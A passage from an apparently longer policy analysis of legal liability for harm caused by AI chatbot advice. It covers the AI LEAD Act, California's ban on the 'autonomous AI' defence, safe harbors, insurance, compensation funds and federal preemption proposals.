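| A doctor approved it unread | As above, unless the missing judgment costs the developer its immunity | As above, with a stronger malpractice claim |
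| A chatbot gave it to her at home | No change from current law | She can sue the developer over a defect, and its terms can't unreasonably limit what she recovers |

The AI LEAD Act would greatly narrow the cost difference for a company that offers its own chatbot, especially in law and finance. It would do less to discourage a clinic from buying software that works alone, since the federal claim would fall on the supplier. The supplier would presumably raise its price to cover that claim. If careful doctors reduced the number of injuries, the supplier could charge less to clinics that employed them, but it would have no reason to give a discount for doctors who approve everything. The bill could therefore reward good review, but only through prices and only if the supplier can tell good review from bad.

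If an update made a chatbot give a million people tax advice that cost each of them $500, the developer could owe $500 million under the bill. Courts created the economic loss rule to avoid such outcomes. But the developer is the only party that could have prevented the mistake for everyone at once, and without the bill those people would mostly bear the loss themselves. The bill doesn't limit financial claims to advice tailored to an individual or cap the total for one error, though Congress could add either limit. It would also apply to suits over injuries that happened before it became law, which can't make past products any safer.

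Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a similar proposal, a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act, which would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. That might make a clinic more hesitant to remove the doctors who supervise its AI advice than the AI LEAD Act would. But Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* described the draft as unlikely to advance as written.

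### California's ban on blaming the machine

One proposal for changing tort law itself is already in force. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone can't argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

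The law would have blocked Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, but Air Canada lost anyway, so the law arguably bans a defense that rarely works. Supporters can answer that companies still try to separate themselves from their software, and that a clear rule saves the injured person the cost of arguing about it. The law also settles the question in advance for AI agents, whose makers have more reason to say that the software acted by itself.

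The law changes almost nothing else. The plaintiff still has to prove that the defendant was negligent or that the product was defective. A defendant can still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. In the epilepsy case, a clinic that had removed its doctors couldn't use "the software did it" as a defense, but it could still argue that it had chosen and tested the software carefully. A chatbot company could still blame the patient for ignoring a warning.

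A developer that sold software to a clinic could still blame the doctor. In California, this could reduce what the developer owes, because each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If the jury awards $200,000 for pain and assigns half the fault to the doctor who approved the schedule, the developer owes $100,000 less. The law therefore still lets a developer limit its liability by having a human reviewer, and it doesn't distinguish between a doctor who read the draft and one who didn't.

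### Safe harbors, insurance and compensation funds

Other proposals would change the consequences of liability instead of who is liable. A safe harbor protects a defendant who follows certain steps, such as documenting a proper review. Maine tried one in the 1990s. Doctors in a few specialties could defend themselves by showing that they had followed official guidelines, but they hardly ever used the defense.

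A safe harbor for AI review would address reviewers' complaint that they get the blame whatever they do, but it wouldn't bring reviewers back by itself. If it cut the share of harms that lead to payment after a careful review from 3% to 1%, the clinic's total cost with careful reviewers would fall from $1.27 million to $1.09 million, still far above the $150,000 it pays without them. Injured patients would also lose $180,000 in expected compensation.

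The safe harbor would be more useful if combined with stricter liability for automated and nominally reviewed advice. Without the safe harbor, careful review becomes the clinic's cheapest choice when about 8.5% of harms from those two kinds of advice lead to payment. The safe harbor would lower that threshold to about 7.3%. The choice of conditions for the safe harbor matters more. If a clinic only has to keep a form saying that the doctor considered the advice, it will learn to produce the form whether or not the review was careful. A legislature could instead require the clinic to plant known errors among the drafts and show that its doctors catch most of them.

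**Compulsory insurance** deals with companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. The startup worth $2 million can expect to lose only $20,000 from a faulty update, but if it had to insure against all the harm, its premium would be at least $600,000. Its insurer would want to know who was checking the advice, and could charge less if the review was careful. Unlike a patient, the insurer could ask to see the logs before anyone got hurt.

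But insurers have few past claims to base their prices on. Some might refuse to cover medical chatbots at all, which would in effect ban them. A legislature could start by requiring a modest minimum of cover. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, together with strict liability capped at €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission didn't adopt that plan. Insurance also does little for someone who loses money on a chatbot's advice unless the law gives her a claim.

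A **compensation fund** can avoid that difficulty by paying injured people regardless of who was at fault. Congress created one for vaccine injuries in 1986, funded by a tax that is now 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Suppose, as a guess, that one in 10 million health conversations with a chatbot causes a serious injury costing $300,000. A levy of 3 cents per conversation would cover those injuries. If 230 million people each had one such conversation a week, the fund would collect about $360 million a year, enough to compensate roughly 1,200 people.

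A flat levy gives companies no reason to improve their chatbots, since they pay the same 3 cents whether the chatbot is careful or careless. The fund could charge more to companies whose products injure more people, as workers' compensation insurers do with employers. It would still have to decide whether the chatbot's advice caused each injury. The vaccine program presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is listed in a table and appears within a certain time. Nobody could write such a table for every question people ask a chatbot, though the transcript would at least show what the chatbot told them.

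*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), weighs several approaches to harm from autonomous AI and calls for research on combining them. Combining them seems right for advice, because a fund would pay patients who can't prove fault, but only a levy or premium that fell with careful review would give a company a reason to employ a doctor to do the reviewing.

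### Could federal law override all this?

Neither Senate bill seems close to passing. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the RISE Act as still in committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists that bill as introduced. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first. New York's ban on chatbots that give professional advice is also still a bill.

Newer federal proposals mostly concern other harms. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports on a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that deals with hacking by AI agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause. Neither seems aimed at wrong answers to medical questions.

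Washington has put more effort into limiting what states can do. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws that, according to PYMNTS, would have covered liability as well as design. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill (Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* calls the vote a bipartisan rebuke). President Trump then turned to executive action. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps:

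- In December 2025 an executive order set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened states that have "onerous" ones with the loss of some broadband money.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

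None of these is a statute, and none abolishes a patient's right to sue. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law this way. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's act, but the state replaced it with a weaker law in May before any court ruled.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that their June draft would have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would now bar new state obligations on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law and rules for deployers. In November Trahan, whose fellow Democrats will control the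 House from January, called for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

The exception for generally applicable law matters because the Supreme Court treated state tort duties as state requirements in Riegel, the balloon catheter case. Without the exception, a developer might argue that a verdict for failing to warn a patient imposes a new duty of risk transparency. The exception should preserve ordinary negligence and product liability claims. It would probably also preserve California's ban on blaming the AI, which doesn't require developers to publish, audit or report anything.

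Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate leaders have also been negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. It would require developers of the most advanced models to guard against catastrophic risks, but nobody had published a text by mid-September. Such a duty wouldn't compensate someone for a seizure or a lost lawsuit. If the final text also overrode state liability rules for AI, injured users could lose claims they have now and get nothing in return.
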